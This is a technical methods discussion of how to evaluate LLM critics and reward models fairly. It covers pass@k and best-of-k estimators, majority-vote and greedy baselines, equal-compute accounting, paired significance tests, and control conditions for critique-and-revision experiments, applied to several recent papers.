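Testers usually sample more outputs than the *k* they care about. Suppose a task has *n* samples, of which *c* are correct. Drawing one random set of *k* would waste most of the data, so the tester counts all possible sets instead. There are C(*n*, *k*) of them, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only wrong samples, which gives

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

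If fewer than *k* of the *n* samples are wrong, every set of *k* contains a correct one, so pass@k is 1. The shortcut 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, where *c* is the number of correct samples, gives estimates that are too low on average.

The same counting works for a critic that scores each sample separately. Sort the scores upwards, so that sample 1 has the lowest and sample *n* the highest, and assume no ties. Sample *i* wins a set if the set contains it and the other *k* − 1 members all come from the *i* − 1 samples below it. That happens in C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) sets. With *y* equal to 1 for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one,

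$$\text{best-of-}k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} y_i\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If samples tie, the tester averages the result over random orderings of them. The formula does not fit a critic that compares candidates with each other, because its choice can depend on which others are in the set. In that case, the tester has to run the critic on actual sets of *k* candidates and give every other critic the same sets.

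Both formulas apply to a single task. The tester averages each over all tasks, then uses the averages to calculate the share of the gap captured. Calculating the share task by task fails whenever a pool is all correct or all wrong, because the gap is then zero.

### A worked example

If three of ten samples are correct, pass@1 is 0.300. Of the 210 possible sets of four samples, 35 contain only wrong ones, so pass@4 is 1 − 35/210 = 0.833.

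A trained critic ranks the correct samples 1st, 4th and 8th. Of the 210 possible sets of four samples, the 1st ranks highest in 84 and the 4th in 20. The 8th never ranks highest, because only two samples rank below it. The critic's best-of-4 accuracy is therefore 104/210, or 0.495. An untrained version of the critic, given a prompt, ranks the correct samples 2nd, 3rd and 7th. They rank highest in 56, 35 and 1 of the sets, for an accuracy of 0.438.

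| Selector | Ranks of the correct samples | Best-of-4 accuracy | Share of the gap captured | Right-wrong pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | any | 0.300 | 0% | 50% |
| Prompted critic | 2, 3, 7 | 0.438 | 26% | 71% |
| Trained critic | 1, 4, 8 | 0.495 | 37% | 67% |
| Perfect critic | 1, 2, 3 | 0.833 | 100% | 100% |

The trained critic beats random choice by 0.195. Its untrained, prompted counterpart already beats random choice by 0.138, so training adds 0.057. Without the prompted baseline, the full 0.195 would appear to come from training.

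The last column is the measure that a test on labelled pairs would use, and it reverses the order of the two critics, with the prompted critic ordering 15 of the 21 right-wrong pairs correctly and the trained critic 14. Selection depends mostly on the top of the ranking, where the trained critic does better. The order of the critics also depends on the size of the set. With sets of two, the prompted critic scores 0.400 and the trained critic 0.378. With all ten samples in the set, the trained critic scores 1 on this task and the prompted critic scores 0, because only the top-ranked sample counts. A tester should therefore fix *k* in advance at the value intended for use, or report results for several values.

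### JETTS and the choice of zero

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces JETTS, a benchmark that includes a large fixed-pool test. Eight generators answered questions from eight datasets in maths, coding and instruction following. Each pool of ten answers has nine sampled at random and one "greedy" answer, for which the generator takes the most probable token at every step. Ten trained critics with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three scalar reward models chose from these pools.

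Their measure resembles the share of the gap captured, except that the greedy answer scores zero. Random choice scores −0.193 because the greedy answer tends to be better than the sampled ones. The last column below adjusts the scores so that random choice scores zero. The adjustment is approximate because the published scores are averages over many pools.

| Selector | Published score | Share of the gap above random choice |
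|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 31% |
| Best scalar reward model | 0.113 | 26% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| Greedy answer, no critic | 0.000 | 16% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 7% |
| Random choice | −0.193 | 0% |

All ten critics beat random choice, which shows that they have some ability to judge, but four do worse than the greedy answer. A developer deciding whether to run a critic should use the greedy answer as the baseline, since it needs only one sample and no critic. Papers whose pools lack a greedy answer omit this comparison and may recommend critics that make a system worse.

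Critics that score similarly on labelled pairs can also perform differently here. Skywork's 8B and 70B critics are four points apart on RewardBench, but the larger one captures about 31% of the gap here and the smaller one 19%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because it pairs responses from different generators, which lets a critic rely on style. In JETTS, all the candidates for a question come from one generator.

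In JETTS, Zhou and colleagues also included an untrained control. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model of Skywork's 8B critic, the prompts written for SFR-Judge. The untrained model did about as well as the greedy answer. Trained critics of similar size beat it clearly on instruction following and moderately on maths, but did worse on coding, sometimes by a lot. Without the control, the comparison would not have shown that training a model as a critic can damage a skill it already had.

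Of the two instruction-following datasets, the critics help on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo decides which answers are good. On IFEval, where programs check the answers, the critics on average do not beat the greedy answer. Some of the apparent benefit of training may therefore be agreement with another critic's preferences.

Results also depend on whether the critic compares candidates or rates them. Comparing all ten candidates in pairs takes 45 comparisons, while rating each one from 1 to 5 takes only ten ratings. Rating worked worse, mainly because lenient critics gave many candidates the top score. Depending on how ties were broken, the same ratings could produce results from very poor to nearly perfect. Zhou and colleagues report the average over tied candidates, which is the expected result of random tie-breaking.

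### Majority vote and the independent panel

On the two JETTS maths datasets where Zhou and colleagues could apply majority vote, no critic reliably beat it. On GSM8K, the easier dataset, only the two 70B critics in the table gained much over the vote, and only with relatively weak generators. On the harder dataset, only SFR-Judge 70B gained much over the vote, with small and medium-sized generators.

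*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compares majority vote with three kinds of critic on identical pools. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, wrote 12 solutions to each problem. In one arm, the same model rated its own solutions from 0 to 10. In another, four trained critics scored them. The third arm used a panel of three other models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5), which Liu calls an LLM-jury. Each panel member solved the problem without seeing Qwen's solutions, and each of those solutions got a point for every member that reached the same answer.

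| Selector | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B rating its own solutions | 93.2 | 30.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained | 92.8 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained | 94.6 | 50.0 | 32.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B, trained | 93.6 | 33.3 | 26.8 |
| AceMath-72B-RM, trained | 95.6 | 56.7 | 30.3 |
| Panel of independent solvers | 96.6 | 56.7 | 35.9 |
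| Perfect critic (pass@12) | 98.6 | 56.7 | 53.0 |

MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, AIME 2024 has 30 harder ones, and GPQA here means 198 graduate-level science questions. Across all seven benchmarks in the study, the self-rating model scores below majority vote on five, ties on one and leads by 0.1 points on the other. When DeepSeek-V3.2 is both generator and self-rater, it scores below majority vote on five and ties on two.

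Liu's evidence supports a narrower claim than the conclusion that a model cannot judge its own outputs, because the baseline was a single call with a generic prompt and a coarse whole-number scale. Liu admits that a more elaborate prompted critic could narrow the gap and does not claim to have tested the strongest one. A stronger baseline could add continuous scoring and repeated judgements, which helped the prompted critics in LLM-as-a-Verifier.

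Liu also argues that the omission matters little because prompted critics are a weaker class than trained ones. The table gives that argument little support. Only one of the four trained critics beats majority vote on MATH-500, by two problems out of 500, and none beats it on GPQA. Three of the four were built for maths, so the GPQA result is better evidence of how well they work outside maths than of how well training works in general.

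The panel does best or ties for best in every column, but probably because its members solve the problems themselves. When the panel and Qwen3-235B answer AIME 2024 directly, their most common answer is right on 70.0% of the problems, while a perfect critic choosing from the pool could reach only 56.7%. As on JudgeBench, the solver baseline accounts for much of the apparent judging skill. There is no comparison with one strong panel member whose answer alone decides the choice. Liu acknowledges that a panel vote does not beat its best member when the members differ greatly in strength.

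The GPQA column also needs caution because Liu's grader may be rejecting correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and smaller model, gets 42.9% of GPQA questions right on its first sample in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' results, while Qwen3-235B's majority vote gets 33.3% in Liu's. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the gap is 69.9% to 43.8%. Liu inspected the six GPQA questions on which the whole panel agreed on a "wrong" answer, and found that two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format. With such a grader, a selector can gain or lose points through formatting alone.

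Majority vote can also be too weak a baseline. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) trains a small model to reconstruct a generator's reasoning from the question and the answer. The model scores each candidate by the probability it assigns to the candidate's reasoning, given the candidate's answer. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, selecting by this score was 0.969 accurate, compared with 0.753 for majority vote. Several different expressions can be correct, so they may split the vote. A few lines of code that evaluate each expression would choose perfectly, so the model should be compared with that checker.

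Korman's figure of 0.969 also shows why it helps to check a result against the ceiling. The generator's pass@32 on Countdown is 0.91, so selecting from at most 32 of its samples could not reach 0.969 over all tasks. The figure presumably covers only tasks with a correct candidate, or a different pool.

### When the correct answer is in the minority

Majority vote and critics fail on different tasks, and an overall average hides this. Leaving ties aside, the tasks fall into three groups. In the first, the correct answer is the most frequent in the pool, so majority vote is always right. In the second, the pool contains a correct answer, but a wrong answer is more frequent, so majority vote is always wrong. In the third, no candidate is correct, so no selector can succeed.

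Let *q* be the share of tasks where the correct answer is the most frequent and *m* the share where it is outnumbered. If a critic chooses correctly on a fraction *a* of the first group and *b* of the second, its overall accuracy is *qa* + *mb*. It beats majority vote only if

$$m\,b > q\,(1-a)$$

Liu's published figures give *q* and *m*, since *q* is the accuracy of majority vote and *q* + *m* is pass@12. On MATH-500, *q* is 95.2% and *m* is 3.4%. If a critic wrongly overrules the majority on 1% of the problems majority vote gets right, it must choose the correct answer on at least 28% of the problems where the majority is wrong but one of the 12 samples is right to break even. On GPQA, where *q* is 33.3% and *m* is 19.7%, it must do so on only about 2%. The same critic could therefore score below majority vote on an easy benchmark and above it on a hard one.

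The overall score does not show how a critic performs on each of the two groups. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's 94.6% on MATH-500 could mean that it rescued every outnumbered answer and lost 4% of the majority ones, or that it rescued none and lost fewer than 1%. It would be a valuable second opinion on disputed questions in the first case and useless in the second. Reporting *a* and *b* separately distinguishes these cases and needs no new model runs.

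A tester can also combine the two methods by summing the critic's scores for all candidates that share an answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. If this weighted vote beats the plain vote, the critic has added information that the answer frequencies lack, even if the critic alone does worse than the plain vote.

Programs and other long outputs rarely match word for word, but they can be grouped by behaviour. On HumanEval+, a set of short coding problems, Liu ran each panel member's program on the same inputs and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. Choosing a program from the largest group solved 90.9% of the problems, close to the best single model's 93.3%. A study of code critics could use this method as its baseline whenever the programs can be run.

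### Many weak critics

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested how much of the gap a combination of critics can close. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question in four benchmarks, and 33 open reward models and prompted critics scored them. Their method, Weaver, turns each score into a yes or no vote and discards the least useful critics. It then estimates the accuracy of the remaining critics from how often they agree, and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. The estimate assumes that critics' errors are independent given whether the response is correct. Weaver needs labels for only about 1% of the test questions, which it uses to estimate how often responses are correct.

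The shares in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Selector | Average accuracy | Share of the gap captured |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 68.4% | 0% |
| Average of the ten top reward models on RewardBench | 69.1% | 3% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 16% |
| The top reward model on RewardBench | 72.7% | 18% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Perfect critic (pass@100) | 91.9% | 100% |

The top reward model on RewardBench, the labelled test, beats majority vote by only half a point, and on MATH-500 it scores 78.2% against majority vote's 83.0%. Averaging ten highly ranked reward models does even worse. The ensemble evidently works because of its weighting, so Weaver's result does not show that any single critic in it is good. A tester could measure one critic's contribution by removing it, refitting the weights and seeing how far the accuracy falls.

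For Weaver, Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored fitting a separate model for each level of difficulty, measured by the ratio of correct to incorrect responses. Calculating that ratio for test questions requires their labels. If the headline results use this ratio, the comparison with majority vote, which needs no labels, is less fair than it appears.

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, which artificially raises the ceiling. In 100 attempts at a four-option question, even a generator that guesses will almost always choose the right answer at least once. A critic that reads the reasoning might rightly reject that response and still lose a point. The share of the gap captured can therefore understate a careful critic's skill on multiple-choice tests.

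### Equal compute

A fixed-pool comparison ignores what the critics cost. Majority vote could have spent the same computation on more solutions. Using the earlier estimate, in which computation is proportional to active parameters times tokens, a pool of *k* solutions judged *m* times each costs as much as

$$k' = k\left(1+\frac{m\,N_c\,(T_{\text{read}}+T_{\text{written}})}{N_g\,T_{\text{solution}}}\right)$$

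unjudged solutions. *N_c* and *N_g* are the active parameters of the critic and the generator, and the *T*s count tokens per judgement and per solution.

If a critic as large as the generator reads each 1,000-token solution and writes 1,000 tokens about it, judging 16 solutions once each takes as much compute as generating 32 more. The fair baseline is then a majority vote over 48 solutions. A scalar reward model a tenth of the generator's size writes nothing, and its baseline gets only one or two extra solutions. Pairwise comparison takes far more compute. If a critic of the generator's size compares all 45 pairs in a pool of ten, each time reading two solutions and writing as much text as one, the fair baseline is a majority vote over 145.

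Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *When To Solve, When To Verify* by comparing majority vote with generative reward models that write one or more checks of every solution. At most practical budgets, majority vote was more accurate for the same compute, and the reward models needed up to eight times as much compute to match it. At larger budgets, the reward models were more accurate, and the best use of extra compute was to increase the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution.

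Critics have their best chance of beating majority vote once majority vote stops improving. In Liu's study, it levels off at about eight samples. On AIME 2024 it reaches only 43.3% with 32 samples, so tripling its sample budget would not close the gap to the best trained critic's 56.7%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted accuracy against the total computation for generating and judging. Majority vote flattened early, while Weaver kept improving at much higher levels of computation.

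A 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA and added only 0.57% to the compute used to generate the responses. With so little added compute, an equal-compute comparison is almost the same as a fixed-pool comparison. The small model was trained on 80% of the benchmark's questions and tested on the other 20%, so a test on questions from another source would show whether its ability to judge responses extends beyond this benchmark.

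Liu compares a panel with majority vote at equal numbers of model calls, and the panel scores 70.0% on AIME 2024 against 36.7% for majority vote. Calls are a poor unit when one method uses several different models, since a call to one may use many times more compute than a call to another. Both fixed-pool and equal-compute results are worth reporting, because the fixed pool isolates judgement and equal compute tests whether that judgement is a sensible use of compute.

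### Choosing among agent runs

Generating a pool of agent runs takes a lot of computation, because each candidate is a complete attempt at a task that may take dozens of steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for such runs called Scout, starting from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Scout reads the record of a run and labels each step as correct or incorrect. Its training data was 1,904 runs with step labels checked by people.

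Rahman and colleagues chose the run that Scout gave the highest probability of being correct. They reused runs collected by Kwok and colleagues, 445 for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 1,498 for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Selector | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, single attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash as critic | 80.9% | 77.4% |
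| Gemini 3.1 Pro as critic | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Scout's lead over a much larger commercial model on Terminal-Bench is useful to anyone who needs a cheap selector, but it does not measure what training added, because the selection results leave out the untrained 4B model. Having that model score the same 1,943 runs would be inexpensive and would provide the missing comparison.

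Ties may also have favoured Scout. Rahman and colleagues describe using a probability only for Scout, so the Gemini models may have given plain verdicts.

The baseline is also uncertain, because Opus's single-attempt success rate is the right one only if Opus produced every run in the pool. If the pool mixes agents, random choice gives their average success rate, and a critic could beat that just by recognising the strongest agent's runs. Calculating how much of the gap between random choice and pass@k the critic closes also requires the pool's pass@k, which the published selection scores don't include.

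Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks, where its lead is largest. Rahman and colleagues kept the runs for their mistake-finding test separate from the training data but don't say whether they did the same for the tasks in the selection test. Their results on BixBench, a set of biology data-analysis tasks, are better evidence of general skill because Scout's training data included no scientific runs. Choosing among 16 attempts there raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

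*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) includes the base model without critic training, but it tests verdicts on single runs instead of choices between runs. The critic starts from Qwen3-30B-A3B and judges whether coding runs passed hidden tests. Accuracy on 43,445 held-out runs rises from 57% for the base model to 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. Since 66.2% of the runs passed, a program that always answered "passed" would match the fine-tuned model.

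The published counts can be used to estimate roughly how well these critics would select runs. Suppose a pool has one passing run and one failing run, the critic's two verdicts are independent, and ties are broken at random. The chance of picking the passing run then equals the critic's balanced accuracy, with unreadable verdicts counted as rejections. The base model accepts 85.4% of both passing and failing runs, so it would pick correctly half the time. The fine-tuned model would pick correctly about 65% of the time, a substantial improvement that plain accuracy hides, and the final model about 75%.

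The forecast is probably optimistic. Some software issues are much harder than others, and a critic can raise its accuracy by learning to reject runs on issues that look hard. This doesn't help it choose among candidates for the same issue. Hu and Chong put all the eligible runs for each test issue in the test set, so they could repeat the analysis within each issue without collecting new data.

### Paired intervals

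Two critics that choose from the same pools face the same easy and hard tasks, so their scores rise and fall together. Separate error bars ignore this and are usually too wide for judging the difference. The better method is to calculate the difference on each task and then the uncertainty of the average difference. When each critic makes one choice per task, the standard error depends only on the tasks where exactly one of them is right:

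$$SE=\frac{1}{T}\sqrt{w+l-\frac{(w-l)^2}{T}}$$

Here *T* is the number of tasks, *w* is the number that only the first critic gets right, and *l* is the number that only the second gets right. With the best-of-*k* estimator, the per-task differences can be fractions, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of *T*. The unit of analysis is always the task, because treating ten samples from one task as ten independent observations makes the interval far too narrow.

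Liu's panel leads majority vote on MATH-500 by 1.4 points, or seven problems. Majority vote misses only 17 problems for which the pool has a correct answer. If the panel solved seven of these and lost none that majority vote got right, the 95% interval for its lead is about 0.4 to 2.4 points. If it solved all 17 and lost ten, the interval is about −0.6 to 3.4 points. Publishing both counts would determine the interval.

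Small benchmarks need an exact significance test. On AIME 2024 the panel solves six problems that majority vote misses and, because it reaches the ceiling, misses none that majority vote solves. Liu reports *p* = 0.001 from a bootstrap, which resamples the 30 problems with replacement. The panel's lead vanishes only in resamples that contain none of those six problems, which happens about once in a thousand. A sign test gives the probability that the panel would win all six if the two selectors were equally good. That probability is 1 in 64, or about 0.016, so the evidence is real but much weaker than the bootstrap implies.

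Scout's 5.9-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench amounts to about five tasks. Even if Scout won all five and lost none, under the sign test one side or the other would sweep them by chance one time in 16. Losses on other tasks would weaken the evidence further. If exactly one of two critics is right on 15% of tasks, it takes roughly 230 tasks for the confidence interval around a five-point lead to exclude zero.

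## Critique followed by revision: separating advice from extra attempts

A critic that writes comments can raise pass@k as well as best-of-k accuracy, because its comments lead the generator to produce new answers, while a critic that only selects chooses among existing ones. Suppose a generator misreads one condition of a problem and solves it in 2% of attempts. Eight attempts give it about a 15% chance of at least one correct answer. If a comment points out the condition and the revised answer is then right 40% of the time, one draft and one revision do better than eight attempts without comments.

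In the usual experiment, the generator writes a draft, the critic comments on it, and the generator revises the draft after seeing the comment. If the revised answer is better, the critic's advice may be the reason. But the generator has also had a second attempt, reread its own work, and received a message implying that something is wrong with it, and any of these could help even if the advice is worthless.

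### Counting the attempts

Each chain uses two generator attempts, a draft and a revision, so a tester should compare *k* chains with both *k* and 2*k* plain samples. Comparing with *k* samples shows whether revised answers are better than drafts, and comparing with 2*k* shows whether revising a critiqued draft is a better use of the second attempt than starting again.

Even 2*k* understates the compute, because it leaves out the critic and the text that the generator reads before revising. Suppose a draft has 1,000 tokens. A critic of the generator's size reads it and writes 500 tokens, and the generator then reads both texts and writes a new 1,000-token answer. If reading a token takes as much compute as writing one, the chain uses as much compute as five plain samples. With a critic a tenth of the size, it still uses as much as 3.65. Providers usually charge less for reading than for writing,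 so the price ratio is lower.

Pass@2*k* gives plain sampling credit if any of the 2*k* answers is right, but someone still has to find the right one. It is therefore a fair baseline if a test suite will check every answer. If nothing will check them, the tester should compare a majority vote over *k* revised answers with a majority vote over 2*k* plain ones.

### What each control subtracts

The invented results below show how a series of controls divides up one gain.

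| What the generator gets after its draft | Accuracy | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the draft is final | 50% | – |
| A fresh attempt without the draft | 50% | Luck, since one new sample is no better on average |
| The draft and an instruction to revise it | 53% | A second look at its own work |
| The draft and a comment about another problem | 54% | Extra text and the suggestion that something is wrong |
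| The draft and a comment from the untrained critic | 58% | Advice that the base model could already give |
| The draft and a comment from the trained critic | 62% | The critic's training |

Reporting only the top and bottom rows would attribute 12 points to the critic, although its training accounts for four. A general-purpose model prompted with the same instructions is a useful further control. If it raises the generator's score to 64%, users may not need the specialised critic.

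A control comment written about another problem should come from the same critic and be about as long as a normal one. A comment on a different draft of the same problem is a weaker control because it can still contain useful hints.

In an early OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained each model on human examples of summarising a text, criticising a summary, revising it in response to a critique, and revising it without one. Because the models had practised both kinds of revision, an unfamiliar format did not disadvantage either one. Large models improved their summaries more with critiques than without, while small models did not improve either way. The advantage applies to good critiques picked from several samples, and sampling them takes extra computation. An equal baseline would generate as many direct revisions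 and keep the one the model rates highest.

### Fresh attempts in ECHO

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the resampling control while training an agent and its critic together with a method they call ECHO. After the agent's original attempt at a task, the critic wrote eight comments, and the agent made one new attempt with each. In the control, the agent made eight new attempts without comments. The gain is the average score of the eight new attempts minus the score of the original.

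Late in training on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, new attempts alone gained 0.23 points, while attempts guided by the critic gained 7.54. On SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, the gains were 0.34 and 3.78.

The tiny gains from resampling are expected, because new samples from an unchanged agent score the same as the original on average, however good the agent is. The control therefore rules out luck, but it doesn't show how much eight extra attempts would help someone who can keep the best one. Measuring that would require the best score among the eight, with and without comments.

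The critic's prompt also included the original attempt's official score and the scoring rules, which the control lacked, so some of the critic's comments may only have repeated the rules. A tighter control would show the agent its score and the rules, then have it try again without a comment.

On WebShop, the critic's advantage over resampling grew from 5.73 points early in training to 7.31 late in training. Li and colleagues interpret this as the critic becoming more effective, but the agent was also learning to use the critic's comments. The share of new attempts that fixed the problem the critic had raised rose from 75% early in training to 95% late, as graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairing the late critic with the early agent, and the early critic with the late agent, would separate the effect of better advice from the effect of better use of it.

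### Revision with no critique

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, tested whether revising a draft with a critique works better than revising it without one. They used Qwen3 models of six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, as generator, critic and reviser (the model that rewrites the draft). Compared with the same pipeline without a critique, adding the smallest critic raised scores by about 10 points on meeting planning, 8 on logic puzzles, 9 to 11 on program optimisation and 5 on news summaries. Using a larger critic added little further improvement. On these four tasks, scores varied by 4 to 9 points across the six critic sizes, compared with 13 to 50 points across the six reviser sizes.

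Yang and colleagues conclude that additional computation alone cannot explain the benefit of critique. Their control doesn't quite establish this, because the pipeline without a critique makes two model calls and the full pipeline makes three. Human raters judged 36% of the smallest critic's comments on logic puzzles to be misleading, yet adding this critic still raised scores by eight points. Replacing its comments with unrelated ones of the same length would show how much of that gain depends on what the comments say.

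Revision without critique can also be too weak a baseline. With a 32B generator and critic, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size ended with a lower score than the draft. If revising without a critique lowers the score even more, the critic can beat that baseline even though the user would do better to keep the draft. The tester therefore needs to report the draft's score beside both revised scores.

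### Weak critics against twice as many samples

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, used small models to criticise answers from larger ones. Phi-4-mini (3.8B parameters) criticised answers from Phi-4 (14B) on GPQA and the instruction-following test IFEval, and Qwen3-1.7B criticised answers from Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME competition problems.

| Test | Condition | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
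|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Strong model alone | 50.5 | 62.1 | 74.8 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| GPQA | Weak critique of each draft | 52.0 | 66.7 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| GPQA | One random critique for all drafts | 52.0 | 61.6 | 72.2 | 82.8 | 87.4 |
| GPQA | One "worst" critique for all drafts | 51.5 | 61.1 | 68.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | Strong model alone | 61.6 | 68.0 | 72.3 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| IFEval | Weak critique of each draft | 72.1 | 79.7 | 84.6 | 88.1 | 90.8 |
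| IFEval | One random critique for all drafts | 71.3 | 78.4 | 83.0 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| IFEval | One "worst" critique for all drafts | 68.3 | 76.2 | 81.6 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| AIME | Strong model alone | 71.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| AIME | Weak critique of each draft | 75.0 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

At equal *k*, the weak critic never lowers the score and usually raises it. Jin and colleagues conclude that its feedback helps beyond the effect of sampling more responses. *k* chains can also be compared with 2*k* plain samples, whose scores are one column further to the right in the strong model's row. On GPQA, one, two and four chains then score 10.1, 8.1 and 4.0 points lower than the plain samples, and only eight chains score higher, by 2.5 points. On AIME, the chains tie at one size and score lower at the other three. On IFEval, they score between 4 and 10 points higher at every size.

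The advice may contribute little to the IFEval gain. For the "worst" condition, Jin and colleagues looked for a critique after which a correct draft had become wrong, then used that critique to revise every draft. At pass@16, those revisions still gain 10.2 points over the strong model alone, about four fifths of the 12.9 points gained with a separate critique for each draft. An instruction-following task has a list of requirements, so most of the improvement may come from rereading the draft against that list. Jin and colleagues didn't test this by including revision without a critique.

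On GPQA, the content of the critique seems to matter more, since the worst critiques bring no gain at pass@16 and random ones bring about half of the full gain. But the random and worst conditions each reuse one critique for every draft, while the main condition uses a different critique for each. Varied critiques probably lead to more varied answers, which tends to raise pass@k. Shuffling the main condition's critiques among the drafts would keep the variety and remove only the match between critique and draft.

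### Majority vote with the critic's cost included

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also counts the critic's compute. Its generator and critic are the same size, so it treats each chain of answer, critique and revision as three generations. It compares a majority vote over *k* revised answers with votes over *k*, 2*k* and 3*k* unrevised answers. These are the results with 7B models on MATH, a set of competition problems.

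| *k* | Vote over *k* revised answers | Vote over *k* plain answers | Vote over 2*k* | Vote over 3*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.4% | 49.8% | 50.1% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 59.1% | 50.1% | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 65.9% | 53.5% | 55.1% | 56.8% |

The plain answers come from a generator that was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the baseline is strong. A single revised answer still beats a vote over 12 plain answers. Extra attempts cannot explain that result, but the comparison doesn't show whether the critic's comments or the act of revising made the difference. Xi and colleagues had also fine-tuned the generator in the chain on 12,000 examples of revision.

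Critique-RL's nearest control for revision is SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a generator to correct its own answers without a separate critic. Trained on the same data, SCoRe reaches 56.5%. Critique-RL's critic leads the generator trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 8.6 points, but leads SCoRe by only 1.9. However, SCoRe trains the generator, while Critique-RL leaves it fixed and produces a critic that can also critique other generators' answers.

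Xi and colleagues also compared ways of training the critic. The figures below are averages across three maths tests with 7B models. Fine-tuning used 6,000 critiques written by a small general-purpose model. CTRL, which Zhihui Xie and colleagues published in 2025, then rewards the critic when the revised answer is correct. Critique-RL first rewards a correct verdict on the draft, then both the verdict and the revision.

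| Critic | Average accuracy after revision |
|---|---|
| None (draft only) | 61.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 63.4% |
| CTRL | 66.7% |
| Critique-RL | 70.6% |

Of the 9.0-point total gain, 7.3 points are beyond what the fine-tuned critic achieves. The other 1.7 points combine the effects of fine-tuning, the base model's existing ability and the second attempt. Without an untrained critic, the comparison can't separate fine-tuning from the other two. Xi and colleagues include an untrained critic in a smaller test on news summaries, where it accounts for 0.25 of a 1.12-point gain. The reward model that scored those summaries also supplied the critic's training signal, so some of the remaining 0.87 points may reflect that reward model's particular preferences.

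### Six coding agents

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate the effect of training a critic from the effect of having one, for six agents. The agents worked on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every five or ten steps, the critic read the record of the agent's work, checked it for 12 types of error, such as repeating a failed command, and added a short comment. Each agent had 150 steps with or without a critic and submitted one patch (a set of code changes), so the critic did not give it a second full attempt.

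A small difference in an early step can make two runs of the same agent diverge. To reduce this noise, each run with a critic reused the agent's steps from its run without a critic, up to the critic's first comment.

The critic started as Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model. In the first training stage, it learnt to imitate comments by Claude Opus 4.6. In the second, it wrote ten comments at a time, and Opus picked the best and worst for correctness and clarity. Training then made the best one more likely. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the gain over the untrained critic.

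| Agent | No critic | Untrained critic | After stage one | After both stages | Total gain | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 11.8 | 8.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
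| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 9.2 | 7.8 |

The trained critic adds 10.2 points on average. Its training accounts for 8.3 of them, with 5.9 from stage one and 2.5 from stage two. This supports Gandhi and colleagues' view that the gain comes mainly from training.

Their headline range of 5.6 to 16.0 points is the total gain with the better of two trained critics for each agent. The 16.0 comes from an 8B critic advising GLM-4.7-Flash, and they did not run an untrained 8B critic with that agent. The untrained 4B critic already gave GLM more than half of the gain it got with the trained 4B critic.

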